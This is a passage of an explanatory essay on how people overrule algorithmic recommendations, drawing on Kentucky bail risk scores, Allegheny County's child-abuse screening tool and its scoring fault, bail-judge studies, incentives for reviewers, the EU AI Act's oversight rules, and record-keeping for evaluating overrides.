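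Blame can therefore reduce discretion even when the formal requirement for disagreeing is only a few words. In Kentucky that may have been desirable, since judges had reason to be too strict. But *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson's study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased along with releases. Some of the judges' overrides had presumably prevented these, so nobody can call all the overrides errors without deciding how much detention is justified to prevent a crime.

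### A fault in the scores

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. It predicts whether the child will be placed outside the home and whether someone will report the family again. When the placement score was 18 or more, the tool flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

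The county later discovered that database queries had returned zeros for records that existed, so some workers saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. The fault created a rare natural experiment, since deliberately giving false scores to workers on a real hotline would be unethical. The data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

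| Reports, by what the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Reports flagged only because of a wrong score | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, all others | about 30% |

Workers treated reports with the same displayed score very differently depending on the correct score, which nobody had seen, so they were clearly not just following the number on screen. Visits to the families suggest that the workers were right. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county later provided services in more than half of those with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the others.

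They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated reports less often only in the highest range, and even there they followed 57% of the wrong flags. If they followed at least 66% of the right ones, their sensitivity to whether a flag was right was at least about 0.2, which is low. However, many wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and a family that should have scored 17 looks much like one that scores 18.

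The correct score is also an imperfect benchmark, because it is only a prediction. The errors weren't random either, since a query that wrongly returns zero can only affect a family that has the record in question. The workers could therefore often find the missing fact themselves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think a main reason for the workers' success was that they could still open the original records. The workers had also learned to judge reports before the tool existed, so people hired later might do worse. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. The researchers suggest that a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

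### What a supervisor's signature does

The approval rule didn't stop workers from disagreeing. The county Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed 61% of the mandatory flags over two years. According to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the software now preselects "investigate" for high-risk reports and "don't investigate" for reports that score 12 or less, if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either choice and regularly do.

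We can't tell how many overrides the approval rule deterred, because it applied to every flagged report. A simple calculation shows what to expect. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability w that a recommendation is wrong, any mistake costs E, and getting approval takes effort worth k. Following the recommendation costs wE on average, and overruling it costs (1 − w)E + k. The worker should overrule it when

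w > 1/2 + k/(2E)

If approval takes no effort, the worker overrules any recommendation that is more likely wrong than right. If the harm from a mistake is 10 and the effort of getting approval is 2 on the same scale, the worker needs to be 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong. The approval rule then prevents overrides that would have been right 50% to 60% of the time, which makes decisions worse unless the supervisor notices something the worker missed.

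This changes if workers are overconfident. When workers who feel 60% sure are right only half the time, the extra effort of giving a reason for disagreeing filters out overrides that are no better than a coin flip. If an organisation also required a reason for agreeing, it would remove the tilt towards the recommendation but lose this protection.

### Most judges overrule a better forecaster

Evidence from bail suggests that many decision-makers need such protection. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The study used decisions in one US city, starting in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial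 Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

This is hard to measure because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss court or commit a crime outside. The researchers developed quasi-experimental methods for outcomes that are only partly visible. Such methods generally rely on chance differences, such as which judge is on duty.

For example, suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each get 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 60, of whom 6 commit misconduct. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 15 do. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have released, the other 30 account for 9 cases of misconduct, a rate of 30%. The strict judge was therefore good at picking out risky people. If only 9 of the lenient judge's 90 had committed misconduct, the extra 30 would have had the same 10% rate as the other 60, and the strict judge would have done no better than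 choosing at random whom to detain.

The successful minority seem to have been more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. It fits RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, which found that judges often depart from recommendations because they penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the tool does. These judges are mostly reweighing facts that the tool already uses.

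The most serious argument against preserving discretion is that if most overrides are no better than chance, a rule that makes them easier will lead to more mistakes. An organisation could make overruling difficult, or allow it only for decision-makers with a good record.

The bail finding is limited to one city, and a judge may have good reasons to release someone that are unrelated to the risk of misconduct, such as a sick child at home. It also provides little evidence about tools with faulty inputs. The hotline workers could look up a record that the tool had missed, but a judge has no record of what a defendant will do next month. The two studies also measure performance differently. The hotline workers came closer to the correct score than to the displayed one, but they might still have done worse than a properly working tool.

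A sensible rule would therefore depend on what the person knows that the AI doesn't. A grant reviewer who learns that an applicant's staff are volunteers has a much better reason to overrule a rejection than one who only thinks the AI was too harsh about the budget.

### Paying people to check an AI that is nearly always right

A reviewer finds such facts only by looking for them, and has less reason to look as the AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. An organisation may then give up oversight, put off adopting a better AI, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

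A simplified version with invented figures shows why. Checking a recommendation takes a reviewer effort worth $1. The programme can't see whether the reviewer checks, so it pays a bonus for each correct decision. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $100, and the programme pays it in almost every case, because almost every decision is correct even when nobody checks.

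If each error costs the programme $1,000, checking saves $100 per case on average with the first AI and $10 with the second. It makes sense to pay $10 to save $100, but not $100 to save $10. The programme would stop paying for checks on the better AI, although each check would save ten times the effort it took.

The programme could instead plant known mistakes in 5% of cases and pay reviewers $20 for each one they catch. A reviewer would again expect to earn $1 per check, but the programme would pay only about $1 per case. It would have to correct the planted mistakes before they affected any applicant, and withhold the bonus from anyone who rejected everything. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI systems with predictable weak spots, so that people know where to look.

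Few professionals earn a bonus for each correct decision, and the hotline workers checked records without one. But their tool was far from perfect, and professional pride may not keep people checking a more accurate tool when 99 checks in 100 find no error.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse that output.

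These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

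Article 14 protects the ability to disagree, but it sets no standard for how well people must use it. Knowing about a bias is not enough to correct it. In the city-guessing experiment, people who learned that an AI was overconfident followed less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice. A provider could also meet the requirement with an override button that staff are afraid to press. Kentucky's rule, which requires a few spoken words, and Allegheny's, which requires a supervisor's approval, would both leave a person formally able to override, but Allegheny's takes far more effort.

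### What to write down

An organisation that wants to know whether its override rule works needs more than a count of overrides. Kentucky's median judge overruled about two-thirds of recommendations, and Allegheny's staff overruled 39% of mandatory flags. Neither figure shows how many of those overrides were productive. To find out, a programme should record, for every case:

- The recommendation, confidence level and explanation exactly as the reviewer saw them. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores only because a record of them survived, since nobody could reproduce them later.
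- The reviewer's own answer before seeing the advice, if there was time to ask for one.
- The final decision, a short reason for it, and any fact behind it that the AI didn't have. Kentucky's court data don't show what judges and officers discussed, so researchers can't use them to separate new information from a different opinion.
- Any request to overrule that a supervisor refused or the reviewer dropped. Otherwise, a strict approval rule will hide the disagreements it suppresses.
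- The outcome or, where there is none, the verdict of experts who haven't seen the recommendation or the reviewer's decision.

Expert verdicts are expensive, but the programme doesn't need one for every case. Suppose reviewers overrule 150 of 1,000 recommendations. Experts examine all 150 and find that the recommendation was wrong in 90. They also examine a random 100 of the 850 recommendations that reviewers followed and find that 6 were wrong, which suggests that about 51 of the 850 were wrong. The reviewers overruled 90 of about 141 wrong recommendations, or 64%, and 60 of about 859 right ones, or 7%.

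The 64% is uncertain because it depends on finding just 6 errors in a sample of 100. The true figure could be between about 45% and 80%. Individual reviewers are even harder to judge, because if 20 people made those 150 overrides, each made only seven or eight on average. That is far too few to show who belongs to a skilled minority like the 10% of judges. The programme would have to combine several years of records, or test all its reviewers on the same past applications with known answers, before deciding whose overrides need a second signature.
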